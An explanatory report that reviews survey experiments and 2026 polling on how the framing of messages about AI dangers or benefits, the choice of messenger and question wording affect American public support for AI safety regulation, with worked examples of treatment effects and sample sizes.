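# How framing and choice of messenger affect public support for AI safety regulation

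## What are frames and messengers, and how are their effects measured?

In research on politics, a frame is the aspect of an issue that a message emphasises. For example, an argument for regulating artificial intelligence (AI) may use a frame of jobs, children, national security or human extinction. A messenger is the person or organisation to whom the message is attributed, such as a computer scientist, a senator, a parents' group or an AI company. Political scientists, psychologists and pollsters have studied both for decades on subjects such as climate change and gun control, and more recently on AI. Most of the evidence on AI is American, and organisations with a stake in the results paid for much of it.

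"AI safety regulation" covers a wide range of measures in these studies. The milder ones require developers to test systems for dangerous abilities before release, or to report accidents and misuse to an authority. Others require an off switch (a way to shut a system down) or make developers liable for harm. The strictest are a pause, meaning a temporary halt to building more powerful systems, and outright bans. Someone can favour testing and oppose a pause, so a finding about one measure may not hold for another. When a survey asks about "regulation" in general, respondents may have different laws in mind.

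### Frames

Scholars have never agreed on one definition of a frame; Cacciatore cites a review that listed seven. The most useful distinction for reading experiments is between equivalence frames and emphasis frames (Brugman, 2025, *Equivalence and emphasis frames*). Equivalence frames state the same fact in different but logically equivalent ways, such as "two-thirds of voters favour a policy" and "one-third of voters oppose it". Emphasis frames highlight different considerations. For example, a speech on homelessness can stress a child's right to safe housing or the cost of emergency shelters.

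About nine in ten of the frames tested in political experiments are emphasis frames, according to a review that Brugman cites, and arguments about AI are nearly all of this type. This limits what the experiments can explain. If people who read about extinction become more supportive of regulation, the frame may have changed which considerations they had in mind, or the message may have told them something new. Some scholars would therefore exclude emphasis frames from framing research. Brugman replies that politicians and journalists argue this way, and that equivalence frames also convey extra information, since a speaker who says "two-thirds in favour" hints at which side she is on.

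Druckman (2022), in *A Framework for the Study of Persuasion*, sets out a simple model of what a frame can do. A person's attitude is a weighted sum of judgements:

A = Σ vᵢ × wᵢ

Here vᵢ is how well the thing being judged scores on aspect i, and wᵢ is the weight the person gives that aspect, with the weights adding up to 1. Suppose a hypothetical voter scores mandatory testing at +3 for safety and −2 for its cost to business. With equal weights, her attitude is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (−2) = 0.5, which is barely favourable. If a message gets her to give safety a weight of 0.7, her attitude rises to 1.5, even though her beliefs about both aspects stay the same. The same message would not move a voter who already thinks only of safety, because she has no weight left to shift. Nor would it win over a voter who thinks testing makes nobody safer and scores it at 0 for safety and −2 for cost, because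 her attitude would rise only from −1 to −0.6.

### Messengers

Source credibility is how expert and how trustworthy an audience thinks a messenger is. *A method for evaluating cognitively informed micro-targeted campaign strategies* defines expertise as the messenger's likely ability to give accurate information and trustworthiness as their likely intention to give it. An audience can rate a messenger high on one and low on the other. For example, people may believe that the head of an AI company understands the technology but doubt that he will be candid about it, or they may think a worried parent is honest but badly informed.

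Young and de‐Wit (2025) argue in *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model* that in politics people also keep track of a source's bias, its tendency to make whatever claims suit its own side. In their model, what a source says depends on the truth and the source's expertise if it is impartial, but only on which side it is on if it is fully biased. A listener who thinks a source would make the same claim whether or not it was true learns nothing from the claim. The model therefore predicts that a claim against the speaker's own side persuades more. By this reasoning, a company chief who asks for strict rules on his own company should be persuasive, unless listeners suspect that the rules would hurt his rivals more.

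In the standard test, which goes back to Hovland and Weiss (1951), researchers give people information attributed to one source or another and compare their opinions afterwards. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* cites a meta-analysis (a pooling of many studies) that put the effect of source credibility on attitude change at 0.35 to 0.42 standard deviations. That is fairly large for this field, but the attitudes were measured straight after the message.

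Experiments that use real messengers are hard to interpret. If an article persuades more readers under the name of the New York Times than under that of a personal blog, the cause could be credibility, familiarity or party feeling. Clemm von Hohenberg and Guess (2022), in *When Do Sources Persuade?*, avoided this problem by inventing a news outlet and randomly telling some Americans that it had won a prize for independence and others that it had won an "Ignoble Press Award". The bad reputation lowered trust in the outlet by about half a point on a five-point scale. There was some evidence that trust then made the outlet's opinion pieces more persuasive on gun control and trade, but none on a less partisan question about employment policy. A test that puts a famous scientist's name on a warning about AI measures the combined effect of everything readers associate with the name. That may be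 enough for a campaign choosing between two known spokespeople, but it will not show which qualities to look for in another.

### Four outcomes

Messages about AI can change at least four things, which reports often conflate. Worry is how much the subject troubles people. Policy support is whether they favour a given measure. Salience is how high they rank the issue among the problems they care about. Action is what they do, such as signing a petition, giving money, calling a legislator or changing a vote.

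A message can raise support for a policy while making people less willing to join a group that campaigns for it. Druckman describes climate experiments by Adam Levine and Reuben Kline, who compared a general appeal for action with appeals that stressed risks to health or the food supply. The risk messages raised support for clean energy and made people more likely to call climate change a policy priority. In a parallel experiment, messages of this type made people less likely to join a climate advocacy group. An organisation that measured only policy support would have chosen a message that discouraged people from joining. The proposed explanation is that talk of losses also reminds people how little time and money they have.

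### From polls to field experiments

A poll that asks everyone in a sample the same questions can estimate how many people say they favour a rule, and how that differs by party or age, but it cannot show what would change their minds. For example, if people who worry about AI are also more likely to support regulation, the worry may have produced the support, or both may come from an older dislike of technology companies.

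In a split-wording poll, the pollster randomly divides the sample in half and asks each half a different version of the question. Because the split is random, any difference in answers beyond sampling error is a wording effect, a change caused by how the question or the alternatives it offers are worded. The effect shows how firm the measured support is. It doesn't show that anyone was persuaded, since the two halves answered different questions, and it doesn't show that either answer is the true one.

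A survey experiment keeps the question fixed and varies what people read or see beforehand. The treatment effect is the average difference in answers between people who saw a message and people who did not. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, ran one on 1,936 American adults in March 2020, with a grant from the Charles Koch Foundation. Everyone read a definition of AI. One group read nothing more, one read that AI could make people safer and solve many problems, one read that it "could spell the end of humanity", and one read both claims. Everyone then said how much they supported developing AI, funding research on it and banning it, and the researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 (hostile) to 4 (favourable).

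The group that read the promise averaged 2.59 and the group that read the warning averaged 2.41, a small but statistically significant gap. The control group, which read neither claim, averaged 2.50, and neither frame differed significantly from it. Without the control group, the gap might have been mistaken for proof that warnings turn people against AI. The results show that the two frames led to different opinions, but not whether the warning lowered opinion, the promise raised it, or both. The score is also a weak measure of support for safety regulation, because a person can want AI both well funded and tightly controlled. Participants answered moments after reading a single sentence, so the study did not test whether the effect would last or withstand competing messages.

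In a MaxDiff test, people repeatedly pick the most and least compelling items from short lists, and the analyst uses their picks to rank the items. Forcing a choice helps when people would otherwise call every argument important. But the ranking is relative, so even the top argument may persuade nobody. It also reflects what people find compelling, which may not be what changes their minds. Druckman quotes the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe, who says that asking people how persuasive messages are is "no more informative about relative actual persuasiveness than flipping a coin".

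Researchers who defend such ratings answer that people who find a message convincing tend to move further towards it. But that doesn't tell the campaign which message changes opinions most. Enthusiasts may rate every message highly and respond strongly to each, while sceptics do neither. Ratings would then correlate with opinion change across individuals even if the top-rated message changed opinions least.

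In a dial test, members of a focus group turn a dial to record their approval moment by moment as they hear a script. This is useful for drafting because it can show at which sentence approval drops. A dial test cannot estimate how many voters a speech would persuade, because the group is small and nobody hears a different script for comparison. It also measures only approval, which is often highest when a speaker tells people what they already think.

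Field experiments use random assignment in ordinary life rather than in a survey. A campaign sends canvassers, letters or advertisements to a randomly chosen group of voters and later compares them with voters it did not contact. This is the best evidence on whether a message works when people are free to ignore it. Kalla and Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments, nine of them their own, and found that in American general elections campaign contact almost always fails to persuade meaningful numbers of voters. Those contests were between a Republican and a Democrat, so most people could rely on party to decide. Campaigns may have more room to persuade people about a little-known rule on reporting AI incidents. Field experiments are slow and expensive, and because they test a whole programme of contact, they seldom show which part of the message changed people's minds.

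### A treatment effect, worked through

The numbers in this example are invented. A survey experiment assigns 1,000 people at random to read a message about AI risk and another 1,000 to read nothing. Afterwards 60% of the control group and 64% of the message group favour testing before release, so the estimated treatment effect is 4 percentage points. With p₁ and p₂ for the two shares and n for the number of people in each group, the standard error, which measures how far chance alone tends to shift the estimate, is:

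SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n] = √[0.24/1,000 + 0.2304/1,000] ≈ 0.0217

The 95% confidence interval runs 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate:

0.04 ± 1.96 × 0.0217, or about −0.3 to 8.3 points

The data are thus compatible with both no effect and an increase in support of eight percentage points. The margin of error is 4.3 points, wider than the 3 points newspapers usually report for a poll of 1,000 people, because it includes sampling error from both groups.

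How many people would the study need? Researchers commonly ask for 80% power, meaning a four-in-five chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real. The number for each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)² = 7.84 × 0.4704 / 0.0016 ≈ 2,300

That makes about 4,600 people in total for one message group and one control group. With 1,000 people in each group, a study has only about a 45% chance of detecting a true effect of 4 points. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so detecting 2 points takes about four times as many people, or about 9,300 per group.

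Past research suggests the effects will be small. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices in designing a persuasive message, such as whether to tell a story or to stress losses over gains. The average differences were real but small. A study will therefore often need a larger sample to detect a difference between two messages about AI than to show that either is more persuasive than no message.

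### Who ran the test, and on whom

Advocates have good reason to test their messages. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters*, analysed 146 experiments that American campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020 on 617 advertisements, with more than 500,000 respondents. A Berkman Klein Center notice (2024) with the same title quotes their finding that "it is difficult to predict ex ante which ads persuade". Three of the eight people behind the study work for Swayable, the company whose testing platform the campaigns used, so they have an interest in showing that testing is worthwhile. The study is especially valuable because it covers the complete archive, including failures.

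Message tests that advocates publish rarely offer that assurance. If a group tests ten messages that have no effect, with a 5% risk of a false positive on each, the chance of at least one apparent winner is about 40%, assuming the tests are independent. Selecting only significant results also exaggerates the effects of messages that do work. With 1,000 people per group, as in the example above, an estimate has to reach about 4.3 points to count as significant, so a message with a true effect of 2 points can pass only if the test overstates its effect more than twofold. The sponsor also writes the question, and may leave out the arguments an opponent would make. These problems can arise without bad faith, and they apply equally to tests that AI companies pay for. The best protection is a plan registered in advance and a full list of the messages tried.

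Studies also differ in where their respondents come from. Bingaman and colleagues used a probability panel, for which the polling organisation picks households at random and invites them to join. Many message tests instead use opt-in panels, whose members volunteer, usually for small rewards. Clemm von Hohenberg and Guess recruited their sample through Dynata, an opt-in panel supplier, and balanced it by party. The sample was still older and better educated than the American adult population, with a median age of 62 and 55.5% having been to college.

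A skewed sample does the most harm to a poll, because a poll only measures the level of support. It distorts a treatment effect less, because random assignment puts similar kinds of volunteers in both groups. Druckman cites work by the political scientist Alexander Coppock, who found that when Democrats and Republicans, or old and young people, see the same information, their opinions often change in the same direction and by similar amounts. If that holds for AI, an opt-in experiment can fairly estimate how much a message changes opinion even if it misestimates the initial level of support. Careless respondents are a separate problem, because a message can't change the opinion of someone who skipped it. Clemm von Hohenberg and Guess screened out people who failed a basic attention check.

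## How much support is there already, and how far does question wording move it?

Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in October, found that 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI, six points higher than in December 2025, and only 12% wanted less. Navigator is a progressive polling project that also publishes messaging advice, but academic researchers have found similar support. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports a survey of 1,330 adult citizens conducted in February and March. In that survey, 65% said that government had done too little to regulate AI, while 8% said it had done too much.

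Questions about priorities draw larger majorities. In a May poll of 1,002 people randomly selected from a national file of registered voters, 77% called federal action on AI rules extremely or very urgent, and 80% would put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation (Fox News, 2026). In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*). Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, adds that eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, while only about half gave promoting innovation that much importance.

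General unease about AI has been level for three years. Pew Research Center (2026) has repeatedly asked whether the growing use of AI makes people more excited or more concerned. In the months after ChatGPT's release, the share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. It was 52% again in June 2026. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in October 2026, 62% said AI could get out of control and threaten humankind, about the same as in August 2025.

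### The AI Policy Institute survey

The most detailed recent evidence on wording comes from *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), by the AI Policy Institute, an American organisation that favours regulation. The institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters through opt-in web panels on 10 and 11 June 2026. It weighted the sample by gender, race, education, age and 2024 vote, and gave less weight to people who failed attention checks. The margin of error is 4.2 points. The institute wrote the questions itself. In 2023 it paid the polling company YouGov to repeat some of its earlier questions word for word, and says the answers matched closely. This gives some reassurance about the panel, but it doesn't test whether the questions are slanted, because YouGov used the same wording.

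The survey used eight differently worded questions about federal oversight of advanced AI. Five made people choose between two approaches, and three asked whether they supported or opposed a single proposal.

| Question | For oversight | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| A bill requiring companies to run safety tests before release | 71% | 13% |
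| A focus on safety review, or on AI opportunity | 69% | 19% |
| Formal review like that for new drugs, or light-touch oversight | 68% | 20% |
| Required review, or voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| A formal safety review before release | 65% | 19% |
| Government-led standards, or company-led standards | 62% | 24% |
| Government testing for national security risks | 59% | 23% |

A majority supported oversight every time, which is good evidence that support doesn't depend on one particular phrase. The 19-point range is harder to interpret because it reflects differences between the proposals as well as their wording, although the institute describes it as a range across framings.

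The full questions in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) also show that the 78% comes from a lopsided choice. The option of mandatory standards mentions preventing bioweapons and stopping AI from evading human control. The option of no regulation puts all responsibility for illegal activity on users and mentions no benefit, such as faster innovation. The report says most policy questions paired each option with its strongest objection, but this one did not. In an earlier AI Policy Institute survey, *New Polling*, 81% of voters in closely contested states and districts chose guardrails over no regulation.

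The question that got 59% support and the bill that got 71% were presented with almost the same objections from critics, that testing could give government too much influence over companies and slow American AI. The objections therefore can't explain the 12-point difference. One possible reason is that government experts would do the testing in the first case and companies in the second; a later section covers distrust of government.

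The survey also covered narrower measures, again with an argument for and against each. Support was 70% for cybersecurity requirements on developers, 69% for protecting whistleblowers at AI companies, and 64% each for export controls and for giving the federal AI testing office a basis in law. Shared safety standards with other countries had the least support, with 55% in favour and 26% against.

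### Why the alternative matters

The largest swing in the survey, 42 points, was in support for a temporary ban on building AI more powerful than today's. Two questions described the ban in nearly identical terms but offered different alternatives. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. When it was mandatory standards, 21% chose the ban and 66% chose standards.

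This can happen without anyone changing their mind, because a forced choice only shows which of two options a person prefers. Someone who likes standards best, a ban second and no regulation least will choose the ban in the first question and reject it in the second. If the same people answered both questions, at least 42% of voters (63 − 21) chose the ban over no regulation but not over standards. A campaign for a ban could accurately report that 63% prefer it to no regulation, while an opponent could accurately report that only 21% prefer it to standards. Readers of either claim need to know what the ban was compared with and which choice legislators face.

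Questions about local data centres showed a smaller version of the same effect. When the choice was between banning new data centres in their community and allowing them with no AI-specific rules, 57% of respondents chose the ban. When the alternative was to allow them with safeguards on the AI systems, 38% chose the ban and 47% chose the regulated data centres. Several questions in the survey used split samples, but the report doesn't identify which, so it is unclear whether different people saw each version or the same people answered both. The safeguards were also generous, including worker retraining, but did not cover water, electricity or noise. The drop may therefore partly reflect how people feel about AI rather than about having a data centre nearby.

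The answer options matter too. When Annenberg let people take a neutral position on new data centres in their area, 30% did, while 49% were opposed and 21% in support. On international cooperation, Fox News asked voters to choose between coordinating with other countries and acting independently, and they split 51% to 49%. The AI Policy Institute asked whether people supported or opposed shared standards, without offering a rival policy, and 55% were in support, 26% opposed and 19% unsure.

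Even when the full results are available, both sides can count a middle option as support. On state laws, 20% of the institute's respondents would let states set their own AI rules, 50% would let them do so until Congress passes federal legislation, and 16% would not let them regulate AI at all. The report adds the first two groups and concludes that 70% want states to keep some authority. A reader could equally add the last two and conclude that 66% would accept an end to state regulation once Congress acts.

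Polls from 2023 show why comparing separate surveys is a poor way to measure wording effects. That April, after an open letter called for a pause on some AI research, YouGov found 58% to 61% in favour, depending on the wording. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, then asked 2,444 American adults a more neutral version and estimated support at 51%. Its question mentioned that others disagreed, and said that "some" technology leaders had signed, whereas one YouGov version said more than 1,000 had. The softer wording may explain the lower figure, although one YouGov version also mentioned opposition and still found 60% support. Rethink Priorities also estimated 70% support for a federal agency to regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Monmouth University had asked a very similar question in January and found 55%. Differences in samples, methods or dates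 can evidently produce a gap of 15 points.

### Agree-or-disagree questions

The highest figures in the June 2026 survey came from three agree-or-disagree statements. In response, 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch, 84% that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should ensure it is addressed, and 82% that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. Between 6% and 8% disagreed with each statement. Support was lower (55% to 71%) and opposition higher (13% to 26%) on the survey's eight support-or-oppose questions, all of which gave arguments on both sides.

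This format is likely to produce higher figures for several reasons. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they are given, especially on subjects they have thought little about. Survey researchers call this acquiescence. The statements also mention no cost. An off switch may seem less obviously sensible once people consider who could use it, or what would happen to a hospital that relied on the system. Finally, the statement about losing control makes two claims, so a person who only thinks Congress should do its job may also be counted as believing that the danger is serious.

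The survey can't show how much each of these contributes, because it didn't test the same proposal both with and without the arguments for and against. An off switch may be more popular than an export control. A poll that split respondents between the two formats for one proposal would show how much the format matters. Until then, the 86% is best read as evidence that few people object to the idea of an off switch, not that they would back a particular law requiring one.

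Support also depends on the conditions a question includes. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) covers a poll in which just over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. It is easier to agree that companies should wait until they can control such a system than to oppose building it at all.

### Party gaps

Majorities of Democrats and Republicans usually give the same answer on AI regulation, but the gap between them varies a good deal from poll to poll.

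| Poll in 2026 | Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, in the Los Angeles Times | AI is developing too fast | about 75% | about 50% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Government has done too little | 77% | 53% |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Wants stricter regulation | 80% | 61% |
| Navigator Research | Wants more regulation | 74% | 61% |
| Fox News | Protecting the public comes before innovation | 83% | 77% |
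| AI Policy Institute | Mandatory standards over no regulation | 82% | 77% |

The four widest partisan gaps come from questions that ask people to judge the present situation, by saying whether AI is moving too fast or whether there should be more regulation than now. Because the Republican president opposes slowing AI down, a Republican who answers "too little" is criticising their own side. The two narrowest gaps come from questions about priorities or rules that people can answer without judging the government. This is only a pattern across separate polls, but it suggests that campaigners would find more Republican support by asking for a specific safeguard than by complaining about inaction.

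AI regulation is still much less partisan than regulation in general. *National AI Toplines* (2025), from the progressive campaign group Demand Progress, reports a November 2025 poll of 2,257 likely voters. Respondents were asked what worried them more about regulating AI, then asked the same about regulating business. Democrats and Republicans differed by at most 9 points on AI and at least 34 on business. In the AP-NORC poll, about four in ten people trusted neither party to handle AI, and only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better at it.

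The AI Policy Institute goes further and calls partisan differences "negligible", but its sample is too small to support that. Its *AI Crosstabs* (2026) lists 362 Democrats and 339 Republicans, so on a question where about 65% of each party agree, the margin of error on the gap is roughly 7 points before weighting and nearer 10 after it. A measured gap of 5 points could therefore reflect a true gap of zero or well over 10. The report also says the widest gap in the study was 11 points, on export controls, but its toplines include wider ones. For example, 73% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans preferred a ban to no regulation, a gap of 17 points. A chart heading in the report claims every oversight measure tested cleared 65% among Republicans, yet 62% of them chose required review, 61% chose government-led standards and 49% supported shared standards with other countries.

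The pattern by age is less clear. In the AI Policy Institute survey, 41% of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those aged 65 and over. Fox News also found that older voters were more likely to call regulation urgent. But in the AP-NORC poll, people under 30 were more concerned about the speed of AI development than people over 60.

### Support without priority

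High support has not made AI a leading political issue. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters polled in May and June 2026 thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but just 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and still left AI out of their top two. Only roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely included it, which, allowing for rounding, is hardly different from the 6% among voters in general. The title's "don't care" is too strong, since a person can care about AI and still worry more about paying the rent. But the result is a reason to doubt that convincing people of the danger will make them vote on it.

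Other polls before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026 found the same ranking. Navigator Research found that more people than before wanted the president and Congress to prioritise AI, though it still ranked behind inflation and the economy. An AP-NORC survey described in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) also put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI. These results are American. Seismic's five-country survey, covered in a later section, also measured salience abroad.

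Question wording also affects how important AI appears to be to voters. CBS News (2026) reported that voters in the midterm exit polls named the economy as their top issue, followed by the state of democracy. Yet *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reported that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. Voters can call any number of issues a major factor but can name only one top issue, so advocates can make AI look important or marginal by choosing which question to quote.

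The exit polls are also weak evidence of support for safety rules. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank wary of AI regulation, points out in *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) that the closest AI came to the ballot was a number of data-centre measures, and that 21 of the restrictions that passed were in Ohio. The two issues are connected, since CBS News found that voters who expected AI to do more harm than good were against having a data centre in their community. But earlier CBS polling traced opposition to data centres to fears about the environment and resources, and a town can vote against one without having any view on whether developers should test their models.

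### The ceiling

If a message is equally persuasive about two measures, it will raise support less for the one that more people already favour, because fewer people are left to persuade. Suppose a message wins over one in ten of those who don't yet support each measure. It would raise agreement with an off switch from 86% to 87.4%, a gain of 1.4 points, and support for government testing from 59% to 63.1%, a gain of 4.1 points.

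This also makes effects harder to detect. With the sample-size formula from the previous section, the number of people needed in each group is:

Off switch: n = 7.84 × [0.86 × 0.14 + 0.874 × 0.126] / 0.014² ≈ 9,200

Government testing: n = 7.84 × [0.59 × 0.41 + 0.631 × 0.369] / 0.041² ≈ 2,200

An experiment with 1,000 people per group would have only about a 15% chance of detecting the first effect, compared with about 47% for the second. A null result on a very popular measure is therefore weak evidence that the message failed. The real chance of detecting an effect may be even lower than in the example, because when 86% of people already agree, the rest are likely to be the hardest to persuade.

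Researchers can partly avoid the problem by asking about measures that divide people more evenly, including a trade-off in the question, or recording how strongly people feel. In the Fox News poll, 40% called AI regulation extremely urgent and 37% very urgent. A message that moved people from "very" to "extremely" might make them more willing to call a legislator, but the combined 77% would stay the same. A simple agree-or-disagree question would not show the change.

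For campaigns, AI's low priority among voters probably matters more than the last few points of agreement. Only 6% of voters name AI among their top two issues, so there is far more room to raise its priority than to raise support for an off switch, though priority may not be easy to change. Support is also high enough that it could fall a long way. Opponents can raise costs that are left out of the poll questions that get the most support, or they can offer a milder alternative. The 42-point swing on a ban shows how much the choice of alternative can matter.

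## Does stressing AI's dangers rather than its benefits raise support for regulation?

In randomised experiments, messages about AI's dangers raise support for regulation, but only slightly. They tend to have a larger effect on what people think of AI itself, though few experiments have measured both. Campaigners can easily mistake alarm about AI for support for regulation, but someone can dislike AI and still see no point in a federal law.

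### Effects on opinion of AI

In the 2020 experiment described earlier, Bingaman and colleagues found that support for AI was 0.17 standard deviations higher among people who read the promise (the "social progress" frame) than among those who read the warning ("Pandora's box"). Participants also saw an Amazon smart speaker and the Siri logo, two humanlike household robots, menacing machines from the *Terminator* and *Avengers* films, or no picture at all. The pictures made no significant difference on their own, but their effect depended on the text. Support for AI ranged from 2.70 out of 4 among people who read the promise beside the speaker and the Siri logo to 2.22 among those who read the warning beside the film machines.

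That range of 0.48 is larger than the 0.18 difference between the two texts, but it compares the highest and lowest of 16 groups, each with only about 120 people. With a standard deviation of about 0.9, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.3 points between the highest and lowest groups. The result is a reason to test matching words and pictures again, but it doesn't show how much a campaign would gain from using them.

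One sentence may also be too little to change anyone's view. In May 2024, researchers funded by Georgia State University tested full-length mock news articles on Americans from an opt-in panel, matched to the census. One group of 829 read a 426-word article about AI's benefits, including better diagnosis, more efficient work, facial recognition for public safety and personalised teaching. Another 877 read a 405-word article that covered the same subjects but stressed the harms, for example that students might no longer learn to write. A control group of 1,330 read only a one-sentence definition of AI.

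Everyone then answered questions on seven-point scales. Compared with the control group, readers of the danger article were 0.67 points less supportive of developing AI further, and readers of the benefit article were 0.24 points more supportive. The published text gives the same two figures for a second question, whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, so one pair may be a copying error. Beliefs about AI's effects on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life were 0.80 points more negative among readers of the danger article and 0.40 points more positive among readers of the benefit article. The danger article therefore had at least twice as large an effect as the benefit article. Each article combined several arguments, so the experiment can't show which of them changed readers' views.

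The screening may have affected these figures. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, which could affect only the two groups given one to read. If they assigned people equally to the three groups, this rule would help explain why the control group ended up so much larger. It would also mean they compared patient readers with a control group that still included some hasty ones.

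People can distrust AI advances even when the text describing them mentions no danger. Nikolova and Angrisani (2025), in *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, gave 1,491 members of an American probability panel three paragraphs about advances in linguistics, medicine and dating. One group read about AI, including the language model GPT-4, a program that detects cervical cancer and the companion chatbot Replika. The other read about non-AI scientific advances in the same fields. People trusted the AI advances less. The gap was smallest in medicine and largest in personal relationships. The Institute for Humane Studies, a classical-liberal organisation, supported the research.

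Despite the paper's title, the experiment can't show that learning about AI lowers trust, because it had no comparison group that read nothing. The two sets of paragraphs also described different advances. Some of the gap in trust on dating may reflect what people think of romance with a chatbot, and they might be just as wary of a chatbot that used no AI. The experiment measured trust in the advances, not support for regulation.

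### Effects on support for rules

The researchers behind the mock articles did ask about regulation. Participants rated how important it was for the federal government to regulate the further development of AI, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). The danger article raised the average by 0.21 points, with a p-value of 0.008. A p-value of that size means the estimate lies about 2.65 standard errors from zero, which gives a rough confidence interval:

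SE ≈ 0.21 / 2.65 ≈ 0.08

0.21 ± 1.96 × 0.08, or about 0.05 to 0.37 points

The effect is therefore probably real, but it could be very small. The benefit article had no significant effect on support for regulation, even though it made people keener on AI, so hopeful stories about AI may do little to reduce that support. This may depend on which benefit is described, because *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) found that positive messages about AI and the environment lowered support for regulation.

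In the largest experiment, *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024, with grants from the Italian province of Bolzano. A control group of 3,304 read no message. The others each read one of three short speeches about automation and AI by an invented politician. In the optimistic speech, the politician described rising productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote the technology. In the pessimistic speech, the politician described job losses, falling wages and "tech tycoons" collecting the benefits, and promised to protect workers. A balanced speech combined the two. Readers had to answer questions about their speech correctly before continuing.

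In the control group, 64% said that politicians should intervene on automation and AI. The pessimistic speech raised this share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced speech by 4.0, while the optimistic speech lowered it by 2.6. The evidence for the decrease is weaker, because it is not statistically significant without adjusting for other variables. The balanced speech had more than half the effect of the pessimistic one, which is encouraging for campaigners who feel obliged to mention AI's benefits.

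On this question, Battiston and colleagues' estimates vary so much between the three countries that an average is a poor guide to any one of them. The researchers nevertheless describe their findings as similar in all three. The pessimistic speech raised demand for intervention by 10.8 points in Italy, 6.3 in the United States and 2.7 in Germany, where the effect wasn't statistically significant. The difference between Italy and Germany is 8.1 points, with a standard error of about 3, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The optimistic speech lowered demand by 5.7 points in the United States and had almost no effect in Italy.

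"Intervene" is also vague, since someone who wants the government to subsidise AI and someone who wants the government to ban it could both say yes. When Battiston and colleagues let people choose from nine specific policies, the contrast between danger and benefit mostly disappeared. One of their categories, constraints on big technology companies, combined stronger regulation of AI and social media with the break-up of monopolies. Among the 10,877 people who passed an attention check, the pessimistic speech raised support for these constraints by 2.5 points, the optimistic speech by 2.4 and the balanced speech by 4.8.

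Oddly, people who read a speech praising AI showed more support for constraints on AI companies than the control group did. Simply reading about the subject may have led people to choose more policies. Or the questions about the speech, which the control group did not get, may have driven away careless respondents and left people more willing to work through a list. Reweighting the groups by age, gender, education, income and employment made the main results slightly stronger, but those weights cannot correct for differences in care or patience.

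### Souring people on AI and winning them to regulation

In the mock-article experiment, the danger article reduced support for developing AI by about three times as much as it increased the perceived importance of regulation. This is the clearest case of the two outcomes changing by different amounts. The comparison is rough, because the two questions used different seven-point scales, and people who already rated regulation as extremely important could not rate it any higher. But this ceiling can't fully explain the difference. If people's opinion of AI determined their opinion of regulation, the benefit article should have lowered support for regulation, which had plenty of room to fall, but it did not.

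A warning gives people a reason to want a particular rule only if they think the rule would prevent the harm. A voter who reads that AI may take her job has a new reason to dislike AI, but not to make developers test whether their systems could help someone build bioweapons, because the test would not save her job. She might prefer retraining, a tax on robots or a different government. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, the pessimistic speech made people 12.1 points more likely to mention job losses when they gave reasons for or against intervention, so they had absorbed the message. But it increased support for constraints on technology companies no more than the optimistic speech did.

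The researchers also asked participants in the mock-article experiment whether scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before they release more AI applications, which is close to the idea of testing before release. The danger article raised agreement by 0.31 points, somewhat more than it raised how important participants considered federal regulation. Some people may support caution more than they support federal involvement, but the researchers did not test whether the two effects differed.

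The same article reduced trust in science by 0.22 points, which could hurt a campaign that relies on scientists to explain AI's dangers. The benefit article had no significant effect on trust in science, so a hopeful message wouldn't restore that trust.

### Why AI has not divided voters more

Battiston and colleagues studied why AI had not become a strongly polarising issue even though people wanted action on it. In their control group, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Yet the leaders of the main parties in all three countries said very little about AI on Facebook, and their election programmes barely mentioned it.

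The researchers think this is because arguments about AI draw people towards the middle. Each speech had the most effect on people who started with the opposite view. The optimistic speech, for example, reduced demand for intervention only among people who had been pessimistic. The effects did not differ significantly between left-wing and right-wing participants. Participants were also offered a choice of an optimistic, a pessimistic and a balanced petition. Among those still willing to sign one, people who had read the optimistic or balanced speech leaned more towards the balanced petition. Parties would gain little from using an issue like this to set their voters against the other side's.

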